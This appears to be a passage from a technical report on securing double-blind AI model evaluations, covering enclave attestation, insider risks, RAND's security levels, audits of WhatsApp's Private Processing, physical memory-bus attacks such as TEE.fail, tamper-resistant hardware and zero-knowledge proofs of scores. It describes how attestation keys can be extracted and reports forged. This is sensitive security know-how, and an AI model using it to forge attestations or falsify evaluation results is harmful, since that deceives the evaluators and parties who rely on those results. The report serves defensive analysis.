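Engineers also have to remove flawed versions of the enclave software from the list. If they leave a flawed version's measurement in A, an attacker can start that version, exploit the flaw and collect the key, and the attestation report would still be genuine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". They also recommend logging every use of the key service and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline except when the enclave needs a key. This would suit evaluations, since each test has a scheduled start.

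None of this protects copies of the weights outside the system. Unless the provider also trains the model in an enclave, an unencrypted copy exists before provisioning, and an insider at the provider could steal that copy or an insecure backup. A secure evaluation mainly avoids creating another place where the model could be stolen.

### The accelerator and the build

AI models usually run on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the enclave's protection has to extend to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this.

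With native support, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation, as NVIDIA's H100 does. In one version, the host's programs pass along encrypted data that only the accelerator can decrypt. In another, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, so both devices need protection.

The alternative is to attach an accelerator without these features to an enclave on the main processor. The processor or hypervisor then lets only that enclave use the accelerator, or the designers treat an entire protected virtual machine as the enclave. Data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and the paper concedes that this approach is "not airtight". Native support is therefore the better choice when the operator is an adversary. The paper does not cover the links between accelerators, although the largest models need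 several accelerators.

The build engineer is a threat even when everyone has read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that if a single party controls the build, the others lose their assurance. Reproducible builds solve much of this problem if every stage is reproducible, including packaging the enclave image. Where that is impractical, analysts can compare the compiled program with the source, or the parties can use an image that a third party has built and checked.

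Rebuilding does not detect a corrupt tool that both sides share. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk whose speakers found a build environment that downloaded enclave tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools. If the provider and the evaluator used the same infected compiler, they could produce identical malicious programs and find nothing wrong.

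### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining dangers into systemic and introduced risks. Systemic risks come from the components the system relies on, and include flaws in the processor or GPU, a broken cipher, a stolen attestation key, and malicious code planted at a vendor. Introduced risks come from the team's own work, such as leaving debugging switched on, giving the enclave too much network access, or writing a careless key policy.

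This division helps show who can reduce each insider risk. A hardware-vendor employee who plants a flaw creates a systemic risk, and the provider can do little except install patches quickly and look for flaws itself. Build engineers and key custodians pose introduced risks, which the provider can reduce through security reviews and simulated attacks. The evaluator's analyst fits neither group well, because the paper covers ordinary model use and excludes interpretability research.

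### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers that a system at that level should be likely to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups working on a low-priority target |
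| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist organisations |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The strongest states making their greatest effort |

RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model for security level 2 (SL2), although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It adds them at SL3 but doesn't introduce confidential computing until SL4, so against an ordinary disgruntled employee it relies on giving fewer people access, making them work through interfaces that resist copying, requiring several people to authorise sensitive actions, and running a programme to detect insider threats. At SL4 and above, the employee may be working for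 a foreign state. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic present confidential inference as a tool for SL4 and SL5. They read RAND's report as requiring, at these levels, an enclave that resists physical attack, an encryption key that is generated and stored inside it, and code that auditors have checked in advance. The convenient version of the design runs the key service in the host's cloud, so it does not meet the key requirement. Moving the service into the enclave would meet it, but the design would still be only one part of an SL4 system, which also needs measures such as isolated storage for the weights and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. RAND's support for the design isn't independent, since Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), co-wrote the RAND report.

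The levels are also a poor guide to the rest of an evaluation's security. RAND focuses on theft of the weights and excludes the model's integrity, so a provider could reach SL3 even if one of its employees could still falsify a score or copy the evaluator's questions. The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts and on published sources, and RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance scheme.

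Developers' current security levels are not public. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If that is right, protection against insiders is still incomplete at many of the companies whose models need testing.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. WhatsApp's Private Processing system lets users ask an AI model to summarise their messages without giving up that privacy. The messages go to enclaves on Meta's servers, which use AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The system serves users and is not an evaluation enclave, so it has no secret test and produces no score. Meta owns the service and runs the machines.

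The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system before its launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. The high-severity findings fall into three groups.

| Problem | High-severity findings |
|---|---|
| Inputs outside the measurement | Environment variables; tables describing the hardware |
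| Incomplete checks of the attestation | Replayed reports; unverified firmware version; reports from machines outside Meta; unchecked GPU attestation |
| Obstacles to outside review | Enclave images that outsiders could not reproduce; weak separation of entries in the public log |

Most of the medium findings concerned users' anonymity, which matters less in an evaluation because the parties know each other.

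Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, reports that Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch and partly resolved four. Meta chose not to fix the other eight, all rated low or informational, and gave reasons for each. According to the introduction, Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that undermined WhatsApp's privacy. Meta therefore addressed every high and medium finding, but up to four of those may have been only partly fixed. For instance, full reproducibility of the enclave images was still a challenge.

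NCC Group, another security company, audited the same system. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings from that review and 49 across both reviews, although some may overlap. NCC Group (2025) cautions that its time was fixed and that no such review could be exhaustive.

### A correct attestation of a compromised system

The environment-variable flaw shows how an insider can defeat an enclave without breaking it. Environment variables are settings a program reads when it starts. Meta's system loaded some of them after the hardware had measured the software. According to Trail of Bits, a malicious insider at Meta could have used one to load extra code, which might then have copied every message to a secret server. The user's phone would still have received a valid attestation, because the measured software had not changed.

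A short formula shows the general problem. Let c be everything that the hardware measures and u everything that the enclave reads without measuring. The enclave's behaviour depends on both:

B = f(c, u).

The attestation fixes only the hash of c, so an attacker who controls u can change B without changing the hash. To prevent this, the designers can include u in the measurement or write c so that it accepts only values of u for which f(c, u) is safe.

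Meta used both remedies. It kept the environment variables outside the measurement but restricted the characters they could contain and rejected known dangerous settings. The hardware tables tell the operating system which devices are present, and a malicious hypervisor could have used them to add a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta changed the start-up process so that any tampering with these tables would alter the measurement. Measuring an input is safer when its correct value is known in advance, because a filter has to block every harmful value.

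Other findings concerned how users' phones checked the evidence. The phones accepted the firmware version stated in the attestation report, which compromised firmware could falsify. They now check the version in a certificate signed by AMD. The reports also contained no fresh random value, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave and stolen its keys could have reused its report indefinitely to impersonate Meta's service. Meta fixed this by tying each report to a single connection.

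### What carries over to an evaluation

An evaluation enclave also reads settings that affect the result, which may include the instructions given to the model before each question, the randomness of its answers, the number of attempts allowed and whether a safety filter is on. If an operator can change these settings after the measurement, the score can be misleading even when the hashes of the model, test code and test data are all correct. The attestation of the score therefore also needs to cover a hash of every setting.

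Unchecked GPU attestation could be even more harmful in an evaluation than in WhatsApp, where the secrets at risk are users' messages. An evaluation enclave that sent data to an unverified GPU could expose both the provider's weights and the evaluator's questions.

Trail of Bits attribute the flaws to implementation and deployment and do not consider them fundamental to enclaves, which makes them "introduced risks" in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's terms. Trail of Bits recommend negative testing, in which testers deliberately supply bad inputs or make components misbehave. Before an evaluation, the parties could try an old attestation report, a changed setting and the wrong model file, and confirm that the system rejects each one. They could run these tests with a public model and mock questions, so a failure would reveal nothing valuable.

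WhatsApp also gives outside companies some of the control over its software. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes how Cloudflare keeps a public log of signed items, including enclave images, while Fastly relays users' requests to Meta. An insider who prepared a malicious image for one target would have to add it to a log that Meta does not run, or get past the check. Evaluators could use the same arrangement for approved enclave images. They would still need an honest log keeper, as Trail of Bits notes in one of its informational findings.

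The audit is less informative about the hardest part of double-blind testing, because Meta did not have to run code from an evaluator that might try to steal its model, and no evaluator had to hide questions from Meta. One advantage of evaluations is that they happen rarely enough for people to review the settings of each run, while a service with millions of users has to rely on automatic checks.

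### Vetting people and ending their access

Hardware can verify which program is running, but not whether the person who receives its results is trustworthy. RUSI's framework for third-party access addresses the trustworthiness of recipients. It draws on 39 experts and had support from Google. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but excludes government regulators.

The framework divides access into three tiers, AL1 (black-box), AL2 (grey-box) and AL3 (white-box). In its matrix, for example, permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of model theft, and the ability to change them carries a high risk of tampering. Access to the machines that run the model carries a high risk of stolen credentials and of access that continues after it should have ended. The ratings reflect expert judgement, and RUSI acknowledges that some of the threats remain hypothetical.

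The organisational controls begin before access is granted, when the parties vet the evaluator, screen its staff and assess its security. During the test, they limit access to the agreed task, log sessions and watch for unusual activity. Afterwards, credentials expire automatically, and staff work through a checklist to close dormant accounts and destroy data. Contracts also require breaches and dangerous discoveries to be reported.

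These controls matter most for the evaluator's analyst, who may need to see sensitive results to do the job. An enclave can limit the results to a few numbers, but it cannot stop the analyst from repeating them to a competitor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* similarly notes that some of the methods behind a model can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Confidentiality agreements and the threat of prosecution can deter such leaks but do not make them impossible.

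Past cases show both the need for these controls and their limits. RUSI cites a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing trade secrets about the systems Google uses to train AI. An enclave around a finished model would not have protected that information. RUSI also cites Meta's 2023 release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, after which the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. An enclave could have let the researchers use the model without receiving a copy.

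RUSI treats evaluators mainly as a risk to developers. Its framework assigns every technical control to the developer and most procedural and contractual ones to both parties. It covers much less about a provider's employee who wants to obtain the evaluator's questions. An evaluator could ask for the same controls in return: a list of the people at the provider and the host who can change the software or release a key, screening for each of them, and an end date for their access.

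## When the adversary holds the machine: physical attacks and tamper-resistant hardware

Meta could fix most of the flaws in WhatsApp's enclaves by changing software, but Trail of Bits lists physical security among the wider problems that those fixes wouldn't solve. Anyone with physical access to a server can attach equipment to it, and in 2025 three research projects showed that this is enough to defeat the enclaves in most current servers.

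### What TEE.fail assumed and achieved

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed *TEE.fail*, the most far-reaching of the three attacks. It assumes an attacker who has physical access to the server and controls its system software, as a host does. The researchers' equipment observes encrypted data travelling between the processor and the memory chips. They built it with second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000.

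On an Intel server that passed every check as fully up to date, the researchers obtained a signing key that Intel vouches for. With it, they could sign a report containing any measurements they liked, for a machine with no enclave running, and the report still passed verification. They also passed NVIDIA's check for confidential GPUs by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer while their own AI workload ran unprotected. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks on encrypted memory.

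The attacks WireTap and Battering RAM came first and targeted older hardware. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists which of its processors each attack affects.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Intel server processors | Third-generation Xeon | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
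| Intel enclave technology | SGX | SGX | SGX and the newer TDX |
| Attacker's access to memory | Reads it in encrypted form | Reads and alters protected data | Reads it in encrypted form |

Attacks on DDR5 memory matter for AI because the enclaves that protect GPUs run on the newer processors that use it. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, NVIDIA's confidential mode uses a protected virtual machine on the main processor as its trust anchor, so breaking the processor's attestation also breaks the GPU's.

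### Why a forged attestation is worse than a leak

If someone steals a set of test questions, the evaluator can retire that set, and scores from before the theft still stand. A stolen attestation key does more damage. A dishonest host that has one can forge a report that passes the evaluator's check. The evaluator then sends its questions encrypted under a key that the host holds, so the host can read them. Without running the model, the host can invent a score and sign it together with the correct hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. It can do the same to the next evaluator.

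The loss of integrity can be put in terms of evidence. Let V be the event that a report verifies. A relying party that sees V should revise its odds that the run was honest as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(V | honest) / P(V | dishonest).

An honest run almost always produces a valid report, so if a dishonest host can forge one with probability q, a valid report multiplies the odds that the run was honest by about 1/q. The report is strong evidence when q is one in a thousand, but it only doubles the odds when q is one half. When q is 1, the relying party has only the host's word, because the report adds no evidence.

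When people discover that a machine's key was stolen, relying parties have to decide how many of that machine's earlier results to discard, because the reports don't show whether someone had already copied the key when they were signed.

A single leaked secret can still do wide damage if many machines share it. Chuang and colleagues, without using a forged attestation, extracted a secret from an enclave on the Secret blockchain network, which keeps its users' data confidential. With it they obtained the master key that every validating node shares. A provider that encrypted its weights under one key for every evaluation host would create the same weakness.

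### Why the vendors leave these attacks out

Intel and AMD do not treat TEE.fail as a fault in their products. Intel repeats that attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel has indicated that an update to the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions, cannot change how these chips encrypt memory, so the servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

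One reason for drawing the line here is the cost of stronger encryption. Current server enclaves encrypt data x at memory address a with a key k:

C = E(k, a, x).

The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext C, so an observer can recognise repetitions and learn from them without ever obtaining k. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers added a value n that changed at every write:

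C = E(k, a, n, x).

Repeated data then looked different each time. But the processor had to keep track of n for all the protected memory, and the design handled only 512 megabytes. The industry wanted up to a terabyte for servers. Even the small 4-bit model in the Cambridge prototype needs about 4 gigabytes, eight times the old limit.

The other reason is that the vendors expect server enclaves to sit in guarded buildings. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves. A customer who trusts the building and worries about remote hackers or malware still gets the protection the vendors promised.

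Physical attacks are a problem when people use enclaves to avoid having to trust the building's operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) presents this protection from the operator as basic to the technology. Someone who can break the chip through physical access removes it.

The papers on two of the evaluation designs claim more protection against physical attacks than the chip makers do. *Attestable Audits*, which appeared a few months before TEE.fail, says memory encryption thwarts "even physical attacks". *Double Blind Evals*, which came later and does not cite TEE.fail, states that a cloud company physically inspecting the memory could not recover readable data, because the encryption keys stay inside dedicated hardware. The keys do stay there, but this does not prevent the TEE.fail attack, which works without them.

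### When the host is the suspect

| Host | Secrets most exposed to it | What it could gain from a false score |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The questions | A better result for its own model |
| Evaluator | The weights | A result that pleases its funders |
| Independent cloud company | Both | Usually nothing, unless it sells a rival model or has the provider as a large customer |
| State agency | Both | An advantage for a national developer |

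If the provider hosts the enclave, the party with the strongest motive to cheat also physically controls the machine. The evaluator then most needs protection from an adversary that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

The Gemini pilot had this arrangement, and its processor belongs to an affected generation. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists the pilot's machine type, a3-highgpu-1g, as running on Intel Sapphire Rapids processors, which Google Cloud elsewhere identifies as fourth-generation Xeon chips with DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues worked on the fifth generation, but Intel's list of affected processors also includes the fourth. There is no known misuse of the pilot's machines.

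Google could have cheated more easily through the three gaps in the pilot's set-up than through a physical attack. TEE.fail would matter more once Google closed those gaps. *Double Blind Evals* assumes that a host could then break the enclave only by colluding with the chip maker, but a host that can physically attack its own hardware could do so alone.

Relying on Google in the attestation check exposed AVERI to Google, but it may also have helped protect AVERI from other attackers. According to the Ritual employee's survey, a token signed by Google can serve as evidence that the machine is Google's. An outsider with a stolen Intel key and a server at home would therefore have had to get past Google's service too.

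### Moving the test to a neutral host

Giving the machine to a company with no stake in the score removes most of the motive to cheat, but the company is still able to. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes. It argues that a large cloud company would nevertheless find the attack hard to hide, because someone has to get equipment past the guards, attach it to a running server and come back for the data.

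The attack in TEE.fail requires control of the system software as well as the hardware. A host could therefore also protect against it by giving physical access and administrator access to different employees, so that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. This does little if the host's managers want the attack to succeed.

Neutral hosting also requires the provider to put its weights on somebody else's hardware, which Google did not have to do in the pilot. TEE.fail gives providers more reason to refuse. Running the same test at several hosts would make the score harder to fake but, as with using chips from several vendors, would expose the secrets in more places.

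States are harder to keep out, because every host operates under some government's laws. The survey gives the example of US national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. According to the survey, legal orders to both a cloud company and a chip maker could defeat an enclave completely, though it acknowledges that the part about the chip maker's keys is speculative. A demand for records is also much narrower than an order to tamper with a running machine. But some states have wider powers, and some own data centres.

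The survey quotes a more modest view from Dionna Glaze, who worked on the firmware for Google's protected machines until 2025. She thinks it is a mistake to use enclaves to remove the host from the list of trusted parties. In her view, enclaves serve to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and a cloud company won't order staff to steal from customers when one whistleblower could ruin the business. This is a good argument about a cloud company's ordinary customers, but it is weaker when the company's own model is being evaluated, because the host then has something to gain.

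### Proof of who holds the machine

An attestation report shows that the hardware is genuine and what software is on it, but not where the hardware is. According to the survey, anyone can download the firmware that Google publishes for its protected virtual machines, start it on a suitable server in a basement and get a report that looks like one from a Google data centre.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a remedy that needs no new hardware. Each processor has a unique identifier. The organisation that runs a group of servers records the identifier of each one and signs it. A checking party then accepts a machine only if three conditions hold:

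vendor's report is valid ∧ organisation's certificate is valid ∧ ID in report = ID in certificate.

Suppose a thief extracts a key from a server at home and forges a report. The chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's processor, so the report shows the home server's identifier, which is not on the organisation's list. The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds for Intel TDX, about 36% more than the ordinary check of the report. The organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai works for Acompany, a confidential-computing company.

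Several other schemes have the same aim.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own servers | Prototype; trusts the organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner of the server | Covers Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK keys | AMD, for registered cloud companies | Covers AMD processors only, and in principle only cloud companies |
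| Data Center Execution Assurance | The chip maker and the data-centre operator together | Relies on an additional security module, with its own weaknesses |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Members of a group of independent organisations | Requires people to check each machine |

Intel's scheme is moving towards use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format for a signed statement that a platform belongs to a named owner. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers such a statement needs.

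*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance. *Mind the Gap*, a post about the protocol, presents it as a defence against both attackers who control privileged software and those with physical access. The extra module slows the protocol down, and Sakurai cites delays of about 300 to 550 milliseconds for the module's signature alone.

These schemes are useful against an outsider who pretends to be a reputable host, but they don't constrain the host itself. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and a provider that hosts its own test is such an attacker. The provider could sign a truthful certificate for a server in its own laboratory and then attack that server. Proof of ownership therefore helps an evaluator only if the evaluator would trust the owner alone with the machine.

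### Inspecting the machine

The evaluator could instead send someone to inspect the machine in person. The Proof of Cloud Alliance currently uses human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. According to the Ritual employee's survey, checking every processor by hand does not scale. That problem matters much less for a scheduled evaluation on one server than for a blockchain with thousands of nodes.

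Both parties could inspect the server before the test, close it with tamper-evident seals, and keep a camera on it until the results are out. This would detect equipment attached for the test, but it would not reveal whether the host had extracted the key a month earlier. With that key, the host could leave the inspected server running a legitimate job and answer the evaluator from another machine.

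Two further steps would solve most of this problem. The inspectors could watch the host reset the processor's identity. According to the survey, this gives an Intel platform a new identifier and invalidates endorsements of the old one. They could also record the new enclave's public key at the machine, so that the evaluator encrypts its questions only for that enclave. The procedure would be slow for a model that needs a large cluster, because every server that handles unencrypted data would need both steps.

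### Newer memory protection and a new flaw

Recent processors have additional memory defences, but these protect against other attackers. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which TEE.fail got around, stops a malicious hypervisor from reading a protected machine's encrypted memory, but it has no effect on equipment attached to the memory itself. An Intel white paper describes a TDX mode that attaches an integrity value to data in memory. This value can help the processor detect that someone has altered the data, as in Battering RAM, but it does not help detect an attacker who only reads the data.

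A proper fix would need different encryption hardware in the processor. Chuang and colleagues call for research into an encryption method that varies the ciphertext and still works with large memories. Sakurai concluded in September 2026 that waiting for a robust fix was not realistic that year, and noted that Intel had already discontinued the design that resisted such attacks.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone can extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors, an older generation of server chips. Locks and cameras do not prevent this attack because it requires no physical access. AMD designed these keys so that a chip with old, flawed firmware could not pass as up to date, but someone with the root secret could make it pass. The safest course for an evaluator is to refuse Milan machines. That would currently rule out Google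 Cloud's SEV-SNP service, because Google lists that AMD technology only on Milan. The Gemini pilot used Intel processors and was not affected.

### A device that destroys its own keys

The most ambitious defense against physical attacks is to build hardware that remains trustworthy in an adversary's hands. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for agreements between states that do not trust one another. Each state would own its AI chips and want proof of how the others use theirs. The UK research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

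The device, called a flexHEG, has two main parts. A sealed enclosure surrounds the AI chip and all its memory, so that nobody can reach the connection between them from outside. A separate guarantee processor inside the enclosure sits between the chip and everything outside. This processor can read and encrypt all data that enters or leaves the chip, and can sign statements about what the chip has done.

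If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the device's secrets, including the signing key. Without that key, the chip can no longer produce signatures that others will trust. An optional setting also disables the chip permanently by burning out tiny fuses. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Petrie and colleagues list double-blind evaluation as one use, in which a state could test its model on its own premises with another state's secret questions. The other state would have to trust the enclosure and its design, but not the owner. To make this possible, Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and inspectors to monitor the factories. They also suggest that inspectors take sample components apart and check them against the published plans.

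A state has one advantage that is hard to design away, which is that it can own a great many devices and practise on them. Suppose that each attempt to open one without erasing its key succeeds with a probability of only 1%, independently of the others. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and after 500 it is over 99%. One intact key would be enough to forge statements in that device's name. The enclosure therefore has to work together with an inventory, so that other states notice when hundreds of chips stop responding. Petrie and colleagues propose a register of all powerful AI chips, run by an international body, though mainly to expose secret data centres.

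In April 2025 the full device was still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected the physical security and verification methods to take several years and warned that early versions might have to compromise on both security and the complexity of the rules. Some components already existed, such as confidential computing on GPUs and OpenTitan, an open security chip design. For chips already in use, they recommended simpler measures such as seals and cameras, which would make tampering visible but not prevent it.

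Related work on open hardware was also at an early stage in 2026. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to build enclaves that people can use without trusting Intel, AMD or a cloud company. One of its projects is a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The project is due to take four years, and the initiative's complete processor still needs a feasibility study.

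## Zero-knowledge proofs: evaluation without trusting a chip maker

Enclaves, seals and self-erasing enclosures all depend on a chip that signs accurate reports, so an owner who defeats the chip can fake a result. A cryptographic proof removes this dependence. The provider runs the test on any machine and publishes the proof as a file that others can check with ordinary software. If the provider swapped the model or changed an answer, the check fails.

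### Commitments and proofs

The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, W, which is a short value that fixes them without revealing them. A simple commitment uses a cryptographic hash, H, and a random number, r:

c = H(W ‖ r).

The provider cannot feasibly find other weights that give the same c, and nobody else can recover W from c. The random number stops a competitor from confirming a guess about the weights by hashing the guess and comparing the result with c.

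A zero-knowledge proof then lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that it knows a secret that meets an agreed condition. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the sum. A proof that the program returned 5 does not reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Three properties define such proofs:

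- Completeness: a prover who knows a valid secret can always convince the verifier.
- Soundness: a prover who knows no valid secret has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing about the secret except that it meets the condition.

Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose the prover claims that AB = C for three n × n matrices. Computing AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The verifier can pick a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes 3n² multiplications. If C contains an error, the two results will almost certainly differ. For n = 4,096, this check saves more than 99.9% of the multiplications.

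Practical systems apply similar random checks to values that the verifier never sees. A common tool is the sumcheck protocol, which reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a prover who gave a false sum is very unlikely to pass every round. The prover can also derive the challenges by hashing its own earlier messages, so that the proof needs no back-and-forth with the verifier and anyone can check it later.

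### Proving a score

Earlier papers had mentioned proving a model's accuracy as a possible use of zero-knowledge proofs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) worked out a general method in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* and tested it with ezkl, an open-source toolkit that some of them develop. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier.

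In their threat model the provider is the adversary. It may claim a score that none of its models achieved, or earn the score with one model and serve another. The test is public and consists of N questions xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ. The provider proves that it knows weights W for which

c is a commitment to W and (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ, W) = yᵢ] = s.

Here f(xᵢ, W) is the model's answer, the square brackets equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the score. A customer, a regulator or a rival can check this with a small public key.

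The simplest way to publish the result is to bundle one proof per question. This reveals every answer, so outsiders can look for problems that the score alone doesn't show, such as errors that mostly affect one group of people. A competitor could also use the answers to train an imitation. The alternative is to add a proof that totals the results and reveals only the score, but this takes more computation and someone must audit the scoring code. Both methods reveal the model's general architecture.

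The commitment also connects the score to later use. A user who doubts an answer y* to a question x* can challenge the provider to prove that f(x*, W) = y* for the same c. Challenging a random sample is much cheaper than proving everything. Suppose a provider secretly uses a different model for k answers, none of which the committed model would have given. If users challenge each answer with probability p, the provider escapes detection with probability

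(1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1% and k = 500, this is about 0.7%. South and colleagues concede that a proof generated later shows only that the committed model can produce the answer, not that the provider used that model at the time. A provider could also train its model on the public questions and then generate a valid proof of an inflated score.

In 2024, proofs took too much time and storage to be practical for any serious language model. A small image classifier with about 20,000 parameters needed 3.1 seconds per proof. For a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes), and the prover had to hold a 219-gigabyte key. Checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. Every token needed its own proof, so proving one-token answers to 500 multiple-choice questions one after another would have taken about 16 days.

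### Where the cost comes from

A proof system works with equations between whole numbers, usually modulo a prime p. The prover has to translate every step of the model into such equations, which cryptographers call constraints. To prove a sum of products of inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢ, it records a running total that starts at zero:

mᵢ₊₁ = mᵢ + xᵢwᵢ.

The nanoGPT proof needed 9.4 million constraints, and South and colleagues found that proving time grows roughly in line with their number.

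Some functions inside a language model, such as exponentials, have no short equation of this kind. For these, the prover proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a table of all valid pairs.

Rounding takes extra work too. To divide z by 2ᵏ and round down, the prover supplies the result q and the remainder e, and proves that

z = 2ᵏq + e and 0 ≤ e < 2ᵏ.

Without the second condition, a dishonest prover could choose any q and set e to make up the difference. Arithmetic modulo p creates a similar loophole. For example, 3 × 5 equals 1 modulo 7, so a prover could claim that the product is 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2³¹ because numbers of that size fit the hardware well. A long sum of products in a language model can reach 2²⁹, so the system has to prove limits on every quantity to rule out wrap-around.

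Large models require much more of this work. For a 32-billion-parameter model processing 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups. Xia and colleagues add that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits.

### From thousands of parameters to billions

According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, making a zkSNARK generally takes five to six orders of magnitude more work than the original computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models.

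In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which makes zero-knowledge proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. The proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing. An older system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

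| System | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | 250,000 | CPU server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 2.6 | Yes |
| Attestable, August 2026 | 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 | Yes, according to the company |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 110 | Yes |

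The zkLLM and Attestable speeds come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that such figures come from tests with different hardware, security levels and input lengths. Attestable is a start-up that labels its own benchmarks alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes its framework as able to support an even larger model, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, though this claim is about capacity rather than speed.

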